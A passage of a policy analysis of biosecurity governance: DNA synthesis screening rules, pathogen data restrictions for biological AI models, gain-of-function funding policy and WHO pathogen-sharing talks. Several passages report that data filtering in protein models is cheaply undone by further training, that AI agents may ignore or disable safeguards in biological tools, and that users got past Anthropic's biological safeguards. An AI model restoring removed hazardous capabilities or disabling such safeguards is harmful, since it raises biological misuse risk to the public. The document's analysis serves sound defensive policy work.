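The central idea of NSTM-6 is almost 20 years old. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it to the years after 2002, when scientists in New York showed that they could make infectious poliovirus from synthetic DNA. In June 2006 a Guardian reporter ordered a short, deliberately harmless piece of smallpox DNA using an invented company name and the address of a London house. That December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advised the US government, recommended common screening standards and proposed that federally funded researchers buy only from suppliers that met them.

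Officials chose voluntary guidance instead. An interagency group reasoned that guidance would be easier to update than a law and would not require a new regulator. *Double-Edged DNA*, in Issues in Science and Technology, made the same case, describing regulations as slow to write and hard to change when technology moves quickly. The Department of Health and Human Services issued the resulting *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* in 2010. It then took 13 years to issue a full revision, which weakens the argument that voluntary guidance is easy to update.

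The Biden administration made the guidance a condition of funding. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* on 29 April 2024 under the president's executive order on AI. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, the requirements were to take effect in two stages. From 26 April 2025, grantees were to buy only from suppliers that screened stretches of at least 200 nucleotides. From 13 October 2026, the minimum would fall to 50, and suppliers would also have to look for sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity, whatever organism they came from.

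On 5 May 2025, nine days after the first of those dates, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which required officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. He wanted stronger enforcement and a way to cover research that receives no federal funding. The deadline passed in early August 2025, and the replacement came out 15 months later.

*Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292* (Mackelprang, 2025), written for the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, proposed in June 2025 that grantees buy only from suppliers that had passed an independent test by 1 January 2026. NSTM-6 adopts much the same idea and puts NIST in charge of the testing, but it will not apply fully until 21 months after that date.

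### What applied in the meantime

For the 18 months between the executive order and the new policy, specialists disagreed about whether the 2024 requirements were still in effect. Epstein and colleagues write that the order had cancelled them. On ASPR's page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the federal health department said only that agencies would revise or replace the framework, and promised to update the page once they had.

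Some in the industry kept preparing for the old timetable. A customer notice from the supplier Eurofins Genomics, *US Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Compliance*, said that checks on short sequences would become stricter in October 2026. On 2 October, Ram's *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (2026) still treated the change as eleven days away and criticized the government for not issuing the guidance needed to carry it out.

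In practice, suppliers continued to screen orders only if they chose to. They could follow the health department's guidance, revised in 2023, or the protocol of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members screen both orders and customers. A grantee who bought from a supplier that followed neither probably faced little risk of losing a grant, because it was unclear which rule the grantee had broken.

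The wait produced a stronger policy. NTI notes that NIST's testing replaces an inconsistent system in which suppliers vouched for themselves. But the White House could have kept the 2024 framework clearly in force while it wrote the new one. Screening at 50 nucleotides would then have become a condition of funding in October 2026, a year before NSTM-6 makes it fully binding.

### Who sets the length and the list

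Two thresholds determine which orders a supplier investigates. The first is a minimum length of 50 nucleotides, which the White House set and any later administration can change without asking Congress. The second is the list of sequences of concern, together with the rule for deciding when an order matches it. NIST will maintain the list and the rule.

Until now, companies have largely made their own lists. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* warned in 2024 that a customer might therefore try several suppliers, hoping one would not flag the order. A common list reduces that risk, but any omission affects every supplier at once.

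A badly written definition can also create legal risk for legitimate work. In 2004 Congress made it a crime, punishable by 25 years to life in prison, to synthesise smallpox virus without permission. It defined the virus to include anything with at least 85% of its gene sequence. Epstein and colleagues explain that this arguably included vaccinia, the related virus used in smallpox vaccine. Suppliers worried that an innocent order could implicate them in the crime.

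NIST is well placed to judge whether software finds what it is supposed to find, but deciding which sequences deserve attention is partly a value judgement, which a measurement institute has no special authority to make. The main Senate bill, S. 3741, would at least leave that decision to a politically accountable official, the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary would determine the list after consulting other departments, industry and academics, according to the bill's text as quoted by Fleetwood in *Congress Introduces Bill to Federally Control DNA Used to Create Pandemic Pathogens*.

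### What a stricter choice costs

Lowering the minimum length subjects many more orders to screening. Epstein and colleagues recount that most suppliers in 2006 sold short pieces of DNA and often did not screen them because they feared false alarms.

False alarms happen because living things are related. A short stretch of DNA contains less information than a long one about which organism it came from, and the same stretch, or one very like it, may occur in both a pathogen and a harmless relative, so someone has to decide whether a match matters. Matches practically never happen by pure chance, even at 50 nucleotides. With four possible letters in each position, there are 4⁵⁰, or about 10³⁰, different sequences of that length, far too many for a random one to be likely to match a dangerous one.

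Gronvall told KBIA, a public radio station in Missouri, that the price of making genes keeps falling while the cost of screening stays roughly fixed. Suppliers can automate most of the screening, but a near-match takes up the time of a highly paid employee.

Reviewing flagged orders takes up a larger share of the price when the order is short, as some invented figures illustrate. If software flags one order in 100, and a specialist spends 45 minutes on each flag at a cost of $60, review costs an average of 60 cents per order. That is 0.2% of the price of a $300 gene, but 10% of the price of a short piece that sells for $6. If a longer list of sequences of concern doubled the number of flags, review would cost 20% of the short piece's price, which could easily exceed the supplier's profit.

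At the same rates, a company with 200,000 orders a year would need about 1,500 hours of staff review, a little less than one full-time job. A lower minimum length that brought in another million orders would add 7,500 hours, or about four more jobs. If one order in a million came from someone dangerous, reviewers would clear about 10,000 harmless orders for every dangerous one, and doing that every day might make them less careful.

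The industry argued about this trade-off in 2009. A group of German suppliers wanted software to compare each order with GenBank, the US government's database of publicly available DNA sequences, and a human expert to judge the closest match. Two of the largest companies proposed an automatic check, without human review, against a list of worrying sequences that they would keep updating. This would be faster and cheaper but less thorough. Critics said the proposal was weaker than what many firms already did, and the two companies withdrew it within months.

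Screening also burdens customers, mainly by delaying their orders. The 2024 framework allowed suppliers to exempt sequences that met the definition but posed no known risk, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. A well-maintained list of these exemptions could save more staff time than raising the minimum length, with less loss of security.

### Sequences redesigned with AI

Screening by resemblance works when a threat looks like something already in the database. Gammack warns that it becomes less reliable when AI can redesign a sequence while keeping its dangerous function. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, also expect list-based policies to become obsolete quickly as these tools improve.

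Screeners could instead assess what a sequence would do, and the 2024 framework was due to move in that direction in October 2026. This is harder than looking for similarities because biologists cannot always predict a sequence's function from its letters, and flagging every sequence with an uncertain function would send a large share of orders for legitimate research to human reviewers. Companies already disagreed in 2009 about whether to try to work out the functions of the genes customers ordered.

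Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) posted *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* the day after the White House issued NSTM-6. They write for Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that supports work on DNA security. They think many screening systems may need updates to cope with AI agents, and that screening only gene-length orders is no longer enough because of progress in assembling DNA. They are backing new screening algorithms, checks on shorter sequences and better control of benchtop machines. They accept that screening might one day become less useful than they had hoped, and would then put their effort elsewhere.

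Their goals for 2030 are for more than 80% of companies that supply synthetic DNA or benchtop machines to screen both orders and customers, and for 90% of providers to correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. If the second figure refers only to companies that screen, about 72% of suppliers would screen effectively (0.8 × 0.9). Because roughly 28% would not, another goal is to keep outsiders from learning which suppliers have weak screening.

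### Suppliers who want binding rules

Gammack calls the current arrangement "largely an honor system". Screening costs money, delays some orders and sometimes means turning down a sale, which a less careful competitor can then take. Mehta and Hopkins report that suppliers such as Twist and Ginkgo have endorsed screening bills. NTI says major US companies support legislation that would cover the whole market.

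This support is credible because the companies would bear the costs of a binding rule, but they would also benefit because the rule would raise cheaper rivals' costs. Large suppliers can also spread compliance costs over more orders, and Mehta and Hopkins warn that rules could entrench them and disadvantage smaller firms. Shared tools would reduce this danger, since a small supplier can hire an outside screening service or use an open-source program, such as the Common Mechanism, instead of building its own system.

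The open letter of 3 June 2026 widened the coalition. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reports that life scientists, technologists, national security experts and former White House officials signed it, and that it calls for mandatory screening and record-keeping. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis also signed, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. The proposal is easy for AI companies to support because, as ChinaTalk notes, most of the burden would fall on DNA suppliers and little on model developers. Their signatures are therefore weaker evidence that they would accept limits on themselves, though this does not make the proposal wrong.

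Support also comes from the right. *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, argues for covering every supplier and credits the Trump administration with speeding up the move towards comprehensive requirements.

### Objections to scope, funding and federal control

The most common criticism of NSTM-6 is that it covers too little. About 25% of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding, according to *A risk-based framework*. That figure understates the weakness, because the people the policy is meant to stop are less likely than most scientists to depend on a federal grant. Their orders will be screened only if suppliers choose to screen every customer. A company that sells mainly to universities may well do so, since running two systems is awkward. But NTI points out that a supplier with only private customers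 has little reason to pay for screening.

Esvelt welcomed the policy and hopes it will lead companies to screen all their customers. But he found some of its terms unclear and worried that 50 nucleotides might still be too long. Gronvall noted that scientists can alter or obtain dangerous organisms without buying synthetic DNA. She considers screening necessary but wants more investment in vaccines, hospital preparedness and other defences that would also help in a natural pandemic.

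Money is the most immediate concern. NIST has to write standards, build a list and verify screeners within months, but the policy makes its duties "subject to the availability of funding". 王 reports that Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted whether the money would arrive. If NIST falls behind, few suppliers may be certified when the purchasing rule takes effect. Agencies would then have to postpone the rule or leave scientists waiting for DNA.

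Fleetwood objects to any federal control. He argues that S. 3741 would give the government permanent power over the sequences scientists need both to build a pandemic virus and to develop vaccines against it. He overstates the bill's effect on vaccine developers, who could still order a listed sequence after passing the customer check. But if suppliers faced a rush of orders for a newly listed virus at the start of an epidemic, a slow check would do real damage. Commerce could deal with this by clearing established laboratories in advance.

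### Bills in Congress and California

Senators Tom Cotton (Republican) and Amy Klobuchar (Democrat) introduced S. 3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, on 29 January 2026. It would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require screening of orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. It would also set up a testing programme at NIST for new biosecurity tools and order a review of overlapping federal powers. Mehta and Hopkins call it the first bipartisan bill to require screening in the private sector.

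NTI identifies H.R. 10197 as the Senate bill's bipartisan counterpart in the House. It is probably the bill that ChinaTalk describes as narrower than the Senate's and attributes to Representatives August Pfluger, a Republican, and Chrissy Houlahan, a Democrat. NTI sees strengths in both bills and wants their sponsors to merge them. NTI's preferred version would cover every supplier, reseller and manufacturer of benchtop synthesizers, give Commerce a year to issue binding rules, and require a review every two years. NIST would test screeners against sequences designed with AI.

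California Assemblymember Marc Berman introduced AB 1864 in February 2026 to impose similar duties in the state. The bill had apparently imposed no duties by 12 November, when NTI wrote that nothing required suppliers to screen private customers. A narrower California law from 2022 concerns gene synthesis at the state's public universities. Gammack credits the state for acting but fears a patchwork of state rules, which would be hard to administer and easy to avoid.

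### How the British and European plans compare

| Measure | Who has to comply | Penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSTM-6 | Recipients of federal life sciences funding and the suppliers they use | Loss of funding; up to five years' ineligibility | Full force in October 2027 |
| S. 3741 | All suppliers of synthetic DNA and RNA that the bill covers | Up to $500,000 for a person, $750,000 for an organisation | Introduced in January 2026 |
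| British guidance | Nobody; it advises suppliers and users | None | Published in October 2024 |
| EU Biotech Act | Any business that makes or sells synthetic nucleic acids in the EU | Up to 5% of worldwide yearly revenue | Proposed in December 2025; adoption expected in 2027 |

Britain's guidance resembles the voluntary US guidance of 2023. The European Commission's proposal goes further than NSTM-6 because it applies regardless of who pays for the order. National authorities would audit suppliers, focusing on those that pose the greatest risk. For any company with worldwide revenue above $15 million, the maximum EU fine would exceed the $750,000 in S. 3741. But 27 countries would share enforcement, and some are likely to do it better than others.

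These differences matter because DNA is easy to ship. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) cites a global map of more than 700 known suppliers, only a small fraction of which have publicly identifiable screening. ChinaTalk counts about 34% of suppliers in China and wants screening on the agenda of US–China talks on AI. China has no national policy on screening, although some of its major suppliers belong to the industry consortium.

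A US law could still have considerable influence abroad. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American customers buy 30 to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA, and foreign suppliers would have to comply with the law to sell to them. Mehta and Hopkins think such a law might reduce the risk from roughly half of global orders, since suppliers that adopt screening for American customers may also use it for others. NSTM-6 gives foreign suppliers less incentive to screen, because many of the largest buyers are pharmaceutical companies that do not need federal grants.

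### Why agreement has not produced a statute

Mehta and Hopkins count three federal actions on screening between 2006 and 2018 and 18 since 2022, including several bills, but Congress has not passed a law. They attribute this to problems in Congress that have little to do with DNA screening. Congress is passing fewer bills than ever, and disputes between parties and over jurisdiction can stop even a proposal that both parties support.

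Screening is especially prone to the second kind of dispute. The health department wrote the original guidance, the White House wrote the two funding policies, and S. 3741 would put the Commerce Department in charge. Each arrangement gives different congressional committees a claim to oversight. People who agree that screening should be mandatory could still disagree about whether to cover private buyers, how short an order to check, and who pays NIST.

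Repeated action by presidents may also have weakened the pressure on Congress. Since 2024, a new federal policy has nearly always been in force or on the way, which gives a busy committee a reason to wait. NSTM-6 could have the same effect. *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, warned that only a statute could prevent "policy whiplash between administrations" and give companies confidence that spending on screening would pay off. The long gap after May 2025 supports this warning.

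S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its current term ends in early January 2027. NTI is therefore aiming for a merged bill early in the next Congress. If Congress enacted that bill in spring 2027 and Commerce took the full year to write its rules, mandatory screening of private orders could begin in 2028, more than 21 years after the government's advisers recommended common standards.

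## Restricting pathogen data and specialised biological AI models

DNA screening can stop a dangerous design only when someone tries to have it made. Some researchers want to act earlier, by restricting the data from which biological AI models learn about dangerous viruses. More than 100 scientists endorsed such controls at a conference marking 50 years since the 1975 Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) then proposed five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs). Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reported that the scientists had endorsed this framework, but the paper says only that they endorsed data controls in general.

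### Five levels of data

A dataset's level depends on what an AI system could be "reasonably anticipated" to learn from it. The levels are unrelated to laboratory biosafety levels, despite the similar name.

| Level | What an AI system could learn from the data | Who could use the data | Examples of added security |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below | Anyone | None required |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi | Registered users | Access logs, limits on bulk downloads |
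| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics spread to new species, survive outdoors or escape detection | People with accredited identities | Hardware keys, hidden marks that help to trace leaks |
| BDL-3 | How easily viruses likely to infect humans spread, how ill they make people, and how they resist immunity or medicines | People with approval for a particular use | A secure research environment |
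| BDL-4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses worse than the natural strains | People screened in advance | Facial recognition, full records of where data came from |

Most biological data would stay at BDL-0. The genetic sequence of a human virus would usually be BDL-1. If a laboratory added measurements of how well the virus evades immunity, the dataset could move to BDL-3, and measurements of a variant that evades immunity better than the natural strain could be BDL-4.

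At the top two levels, scientists would bring their code to the data instead of downloading it. The operator of the secure system would check their results before release and would not let them remove the weights of a model trained on the most hazardous material. England's OpenSAFELY already handles health records in a similar way, but Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that such systems are still unproven for large AI training runs. Some other security measures are also immature. Hidden marks in genetic data, for example, are hard to preserve when someone edits the sequence.

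The levels rank datasets by risk, which gives officials an order of priority. But the proposal doesn't specify how likely or how severe a harm must be to justify each restriction, so someone else would have to set that threshold.

### Who would classify new data

Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board of experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. The board would turn the levels into rules that specify virus families, types of measurement and quantities of data. Before collecting data, the lead scientist would classify the planned dataset, and an institutional or regional committee would check the classification by a guaranteed deadline. The board would review the most worrying experiments itself. Scientists could appeal to an independent body.

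The rules would cover privately funded scientists too. Bloomfield and colleagues would rather not leave enforcement to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest funder of basic research, because it would be judging work it pays for. They would accept initial rules from NIH if Congress failed to act. They call for deadlines and appeals partly because of NIH's record with human genetic data. NIH committees can take months to answer an access request, and scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary.

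Bloomfield and colleagues criticise earlier US policies for asking scientists what they "reasonably anticipated" from an experiment, yet they define their own levels with the same phrase. They call the levels preliminary and expect the board to write more objective criteria. Without those criteria, two committees could easily put the same dataset at different levels.

S. 4069, a bill in Congress, would direct NIST to set standards that make biological datasets ready for use in AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026). This aim differs from restricting data but is compatible with it, since consistent labels could make data easier both for approved scientists to use and to restrict.

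### Why control data instead of models

Many people can now train or adapt a biological AI model, but measuring how a virus behaves still takes a laboratory, specialist staff and money. Controls on such data would therefore need to cover fewer places than controls on models. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a summary of work by the National Academies, notes that good datasets are scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures.

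Biological AI models are already widespread. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. The survey examined 57 leading tools in detail, and 61.5% of those it classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source.

Data controls could also make it safer to release models openly. If a developer leaves hazardous data out of training, outsiders will find it harder to restore the missing ability if they can't obtain that data themselves. Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote the proposal, told Axios that developers currently have to guess which data to exclude because they have no expert-backed guidance. She wants legitimate researchers to have access, but not through anonymous downloads.

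The proposal assumes that models need measurements of what viruses do, as well as their sequences, to become seriously dangerous. There is some evidence against this assumption. Researchers used Evo and Evo 2 to design viable viruses that infect bacteria, and Bloomfield and colleagues cite that work as an example of models that relied on sequences without such measurements.

However, the evidence is limited. Chan and colleagues describe an analysis which found that Evo 2's viable designs stayed close to known viruses, and they report that its generated sequences lacked several features of natural genomes. Designing a virus that infects bacteria also falls far short of predicting how a new virus would spread among people. Still, Bloomfield and colleagues accept that they would have to revise the levels if models could learn enough from sequences alone.

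### What happens when developers leave viruses out

Some developers have already voluntarily excluded viral data from training. Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes. The developers of ESM3, which generates proteins, removed many viral proteins from the training data of its open version. Both models performed worse on tasks involving the excluded viruses.

However, anyone with an open model's weights can train it further. Researchers trained Evo 2 on data on human viruses, and the altered model gained a modest ability to identify coronavirus variants that evade immunity. They had no unfiltered version of Evo 2 for comparison, so they could not tell how much of the ability lost through filtering had returned.

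In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) made that comparison with another family of models, training models of five sizes with and without viral proteins. The team came from institutions including the UK's AI Security Institute, Oxford and SecureBio, and two members had also worked on the BDL proposal.

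One test compared the models' predictions about mutations with laboratory measurements. Between the smallest and largest models, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering but by only 0.071 with it. Filtering therefore prevented most of the improvement on viral proteins, although much of this effect came from a single family of viruses. For other proteins, the gain was almost identical with or without the filter.

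The protection was easy to undo. Further training on the excluded proteins restored the lost performance, and the computing cost less than $80 even for the largest model. The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models. These figures exclude the cost of finding and preparing the data, but most of the relevant protein data is public.

Maiwald and colleagues tested only one type of model and trained each version once. They measured skill on viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm. Their result still shows that a developer releasing model weights should not rely on data exclusion alone.

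Other results in the study are more encouraging for data controls. Excluding only some viral families reduced performance mainly on those families, so the models did not readily make up for the missing data by learning from other viruses. A narrow exclusion also achieved much of the effect of a broad one. At one model size, removing the proteins of human-infecting viruses (0.11% of the entries) reduced performance on viral proteins by about 63% as much as removing 4.8% of the entries did.

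Restricting new data could therefore work for viruses that scientists have barely studied, but it would do little to stop someone from restoring a model's knowledge of well-known viruses, whose sequences are already public.

### Managed access to biological models

A developer can instead keep a model's weights private and let only approved people use it on the developer's servers. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes a framework that Sarah Carter and Greg Butchello wrote for NTI in January 2026. The conditions of access would depend on how risky a tool is. A model that predicts the shape of ordinary proteins could stay open, while a more dangerous one could require checks on its users.

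Some scientists already restrict access to their own work. *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026) uses Evo 2 for a defensive purpose, but its code and data are private and available only to "appropriate individuals" after a review. Such a review can work when a team receives a few requests from people in its own field. It would be much harder to apply consistently across hundreds of tools, especially when requests come from scientists at unfamiliar institutions.

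Researchers are also testing ways to confine hazardous knowledge to a part of the model that the developer can remove. Maiwald and colleagues note that developers could then offer the full model to trusted users and a reduced one to everyone else, without training two models from scratch. But someone would still have to decide whom to trust, and a leak of the full model would expose the hazardous knowledge.

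### The July 2026 research policy

The US government has so far placed its main restriction at a later stage, when scientists plan to make or alter a biological agent. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". This is work that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as making an agent more harmful or more transmissible, and that could have "significant negative societal consequences". Trump called for the policy in Executive Order 14292, which also led to the new rules on DNA screening.

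The policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even if scientists use a model to design a new biological agent, unless the work involves a country, institution or person "of concern". The ordinary rules apply once a proposal includes plans to create or modify the agent. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy will convene a group to monitor developments in AI and biology.

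The Congressional Research Service notes that the November policy on DNA synthesis likewise places its duties on suppliers and customers, not necessarily on the developers of design tools. Neither policy would generally stop an American team from publishing an open model that was good at designing dangerous agents.

One argument for placing the restriction there is that many computer designs would fail in the laboratory, so a rule against designing them could restrict a great deal of harmless research. But, like the DNA screening policy, this restriction does not cover people who never apply for a federal grant, and they can also use open models.

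The lead scientist must first state in writing whether the proposed work falls within the definitions. The institution certifies the application under penalty of law. If the research might be dangerous, a panel of at least five experts at the institution helps the scientist assess its risks and benefits. A single national review body then recommends whether the research can go ahead, normally within 90 days. That body may also audit up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists say their work is outside the definitions.

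A scientist or institution that breaks the rules can lose federal funding and become ineligible for it for up to five years. But the policy describes its risk threshold only in words and, like California's "material" risk, sets no figure for likelihood. Research "has the potential" for an outcome if relevant experts would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood". One example of a significant consequence is a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system.

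### What researchers object to

Much of the criticism concerns this wording. ASM (2026), the microbiologists' society, supports oversight but says the policy defines dangerous research too broadly. It also says the policy does not clearly separate this research, which is banned, from "potential" dangerous research, which may proceed after review. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter regulation feared the vague wording would complicate the rules.

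Others object to the ban itself. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), Shahbaz Salehi, who directs infection prevention at a California hospital, argues that ending this funding undermines the main defence against new diseases. Brenna Doran, a consultant, asks what gap another oversight committee would fill and who would choose its members. The policy allows the development of essential medical products, but a vaccine team may avoid a useful experiment if it can't tell whether the work is permitted and could lose five years of funding for a mistake.

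The broad wording also has defenders. Earlier policies applied mainly to a list of regulated pathogens, which was easier to use but could miss an agent nobody had thought to list. Wain-Hobson argues in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that no list can cover everything biology will produce, and he welcomes the policy and its attention to computational research.

More precise criteria could keep this flexibility and reduce the uncertainty. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends that agencies adopt a set of such criteria, with objective definitions that both experts and AI systems could use in reviews. This would help the national body treat similar proposals alike and give scientists something specific to cite when they disagreed.

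The government published the policy on 28 July, almost 15 months after the executive order. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, reports that projects NIH flagged under a pause in June 2025 would stay suspended until agencies finished their guidance and set up the reviews. One passage of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance and another gives them 180, so a project stopped in June 2025 could wait 17 to 19 months even if every agency met its deadline.

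### AI agents that operate biological tools

Many biological models are difficult to use, which has provided some protection against misuse. A user has to choose the right tool, prepare the data and interpret an output that may be only a string of letters. AI agents can do some of this work. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, a Frontier Model Forum brief published on 31 July 2026, cites tests in which agents completed the first steps of selecting and operating several tools.

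The forum thinks agents could increase risk by letting less skilled people use existing biological tools, and by helping experts combine tools to design something they could not have designed before. The first risk seems closer, given the test results. The forum's discussion of the second is mostly about what agents might do.

Agents also make data exclusion less secure. Maiwald and colleagues' low estimate covers computing, but retraining a model also takes some technical skill. The forum warns that agents may help users restore abilities that a developer deliberately removed. It also cites experiments suggesting that safeguards built into individual biological tools are unlikely to be enough, because an agent may ignore or disable them.

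The forum therefore suggests protections throughout the process. A company that runs an agent could require extra authorisation for high-risk work, keep logs and have a person review certain steps. It would need to monitor how the agent uses tools and data, as well as what the user asks. It could give access first to trusted users doing defensive work.

These measures offer little protection when someone runs an open-weight agent with an open biological tool on a private computer. The forum acknowledges that its members can't monitor every biological tool. It points to DNA screening and limits on datasets as further protection, which could cover cases the companies can't see.

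### Vaccines, surveillance and public data

Scientists who make vaccines need much of the information that the higher BDLs would restrict. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers used protein models to predict which variants would evade immunity and to speed up vaccine work. The same kind of prediction could help someone choose a more dangerous variant.

Bloomfield and colleagues reply that approved researchers would still have access, and that officials should lift restrictions on data about a pathogen causing a significant, continuing outbreak. That exception is essential, but it applies only after someone has recognised the outbreak. If infections double every five days, an outbreak grows about sevenfold during a two-week wait for access.

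BDL-1 is a particular problem for surveillance because it could cover new sequences of human viruses found in sewage, and Grimm's proposal for early warning depends on publishing such data within a day. Sequences of many viruses are already public, so restricting this level would hinder surveillance considerably while adding relatively little protection. The board could exempt routine surveillance data and concentrate on the measurements at BDL-3 and BDL-4.

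A broader objection to the scheme is that a large amount of data is already public. Bloomfield and colleagues respond by limiting the controls to newly created data. The controls would therefore do little at first but become more useful as laboratories produced larger and more detailed datasets. Waiting for better evidence has a drawback, because any hazardous dataset published in the meantime stays public.

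### Small laboratories and other countries

Many biological models come from universities, where a few scientists may build and release a model without a legal or security team. Even a simple classification could burden them. Bloomfield and colleagues propose an easy-to-use tool for the first decision and a shared secure computing system. Congress would pay to build the system, and user fees would help cover its running costs. If Congress created the duty without funding the system, large companies could comply more easily than small laboratories.

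The July policy already requires institutions with federal life sciences funding to set up a review panel, appoint a contact and train researchers every year. A separate BDL committee would examine many of the same experiments. Institutions could reduce the work by having one panel assess both the experiment and its data, if it included someone who understood AI.

National rules may also move research abroad. A foreign laboratory could repeat an experiment and publish the results, and the American restriction would then mainly affect Americans. Repeating the work takes time and money, so the restriction might still delay the spread of the data. But scientists who lose access also look for ways around the restrictions. The Congressional Research Service notes that in September 2026 Anthropic reported that users had got past its biological safeguards, including limits on access from certain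 regions. The company described them as working scientists and did not claim they meant harm.

Bloomfield and colleagues accept that their framework can work in the long run only if every country with significant biological laboratories adopts similar rules. They find some hope in the Human Genome Project, in which countries agreed on how to share data. An agreement to withhold data would be harder to reach, because governments would have to trust one another's controls while competing to build better biological models.

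## Sharing pathogens and agreeing safeguards between countries

Governments find it hard to agree on sharing pathogens, and harder to agree on withholding data about them. Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) have been negotiating rules for sharing since late 2021. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a separate dialogue on AI, and some analysts want it to cover biological risk. Both sets of talks affect what any one country can achieve alone, because a virus can cross a border before a laboratory has sequenced it, and people in many countries can use a DNA supplier or open-weight model from another.

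### Samples in return for vaccines

WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025 but postponed a central part, the annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS). According to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), countries would rapidly share pathogens with pandemic potential and their genetic sequences. In return, they would get rapid and fair access to the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies develop from them.

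*WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), an article from Rebel News, a Canadian outlet hostile to the agreement, reports the agreement's figure for the main benefit. In a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer would aim to give WHO access to 20% of its output of relevant products. It would donate at least 10% of its output and offer the rest of the 20% at affordable prices. If participating companies made a billion doses of a vaccine, WHO would get about 200 million, at least 100 million of them free. But the unfinished annex has to define a participating manufacturer. If companies making only half of those doses took part, WHO would get half as many.

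An earlier dispute over influenza shows why poorer countries want to settle how benefits will be shared before they provide samples. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 avian influenza to WHO's laboratories, objecting that companies used such samples to develop vaccines that Indonesia could not afford. Scientists elsewhere then had much less information about how the virus was changing in one of the worst-affected countries. WHO's members did not agree on a framework for sharing samples and benefits until 2011. Under it, manufacturers that use the influenza network's samples sign contracts and contribute money or products.

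### What richer states, poorer states and companies want

*WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes the September round of talks. It was written for Third World Network, an advocacy group that supports developing countries. Negotiators had begun to agree that the annex should cover listed pathogens and new ones that meet certain criteria. Most richer states wanted the definition to "include" these two groups, which would leave room for other pathogens. Many poorer states wanted it to be "comprised of" them, so that they would know exactly when they had to share and what they would get in return.

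The two sides also disagreed about international emergencies short of a pandemic. Some richer states wanted access to pathogens that might cause such an emergency, but would not promise vaccines or treatments at that stage. One delegate from a developing country told Ramakrishnan that poorer states could not accept a duty to share on those terms. This is reasonable, because a country needs tests and treatments early in an outbreak, while it still has a chance of containing the disease.

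Richer states also want scientists to be able to use the sequences anonymously, according to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*. Poorer states object that they could never claim a share of the benefits if nobody knew which companies had used the data. Anonymous access is quick and many scientists are used to it, but it conflicts with proposals to make AI misuse harder. Bloomfield and colleagues, for example, would require users to register before downloading the sequences of most human viruses. One registration system could support both benefit sharing and misuse prevention, although a record of who downloaded a sequence would not prove who had used it to make a product.

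In their 2022 Berlin Declaration, drug companies offered to reserve some of their pandemic production for poorer countries. But they generally prefer voluntary commitments and oppose conditions that could delay their access to pathogens. Negotiating a contract during an outbreak would indeed take time, but companies could avoid most of that delay by signing a standard contract beforehand, as influenza vaccine makers already do.

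In July, Hindustan Times reported that the proposed system would not require users to sign enforceable standard contracts with WHO. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reported that by November negotiators had made progress on sharing benefits within a legally binding system. This suggests the talks had moved somewhat towards the poorer states' position, but negotiators had not agreed on a final text.

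### When a detection becomes a duty to report

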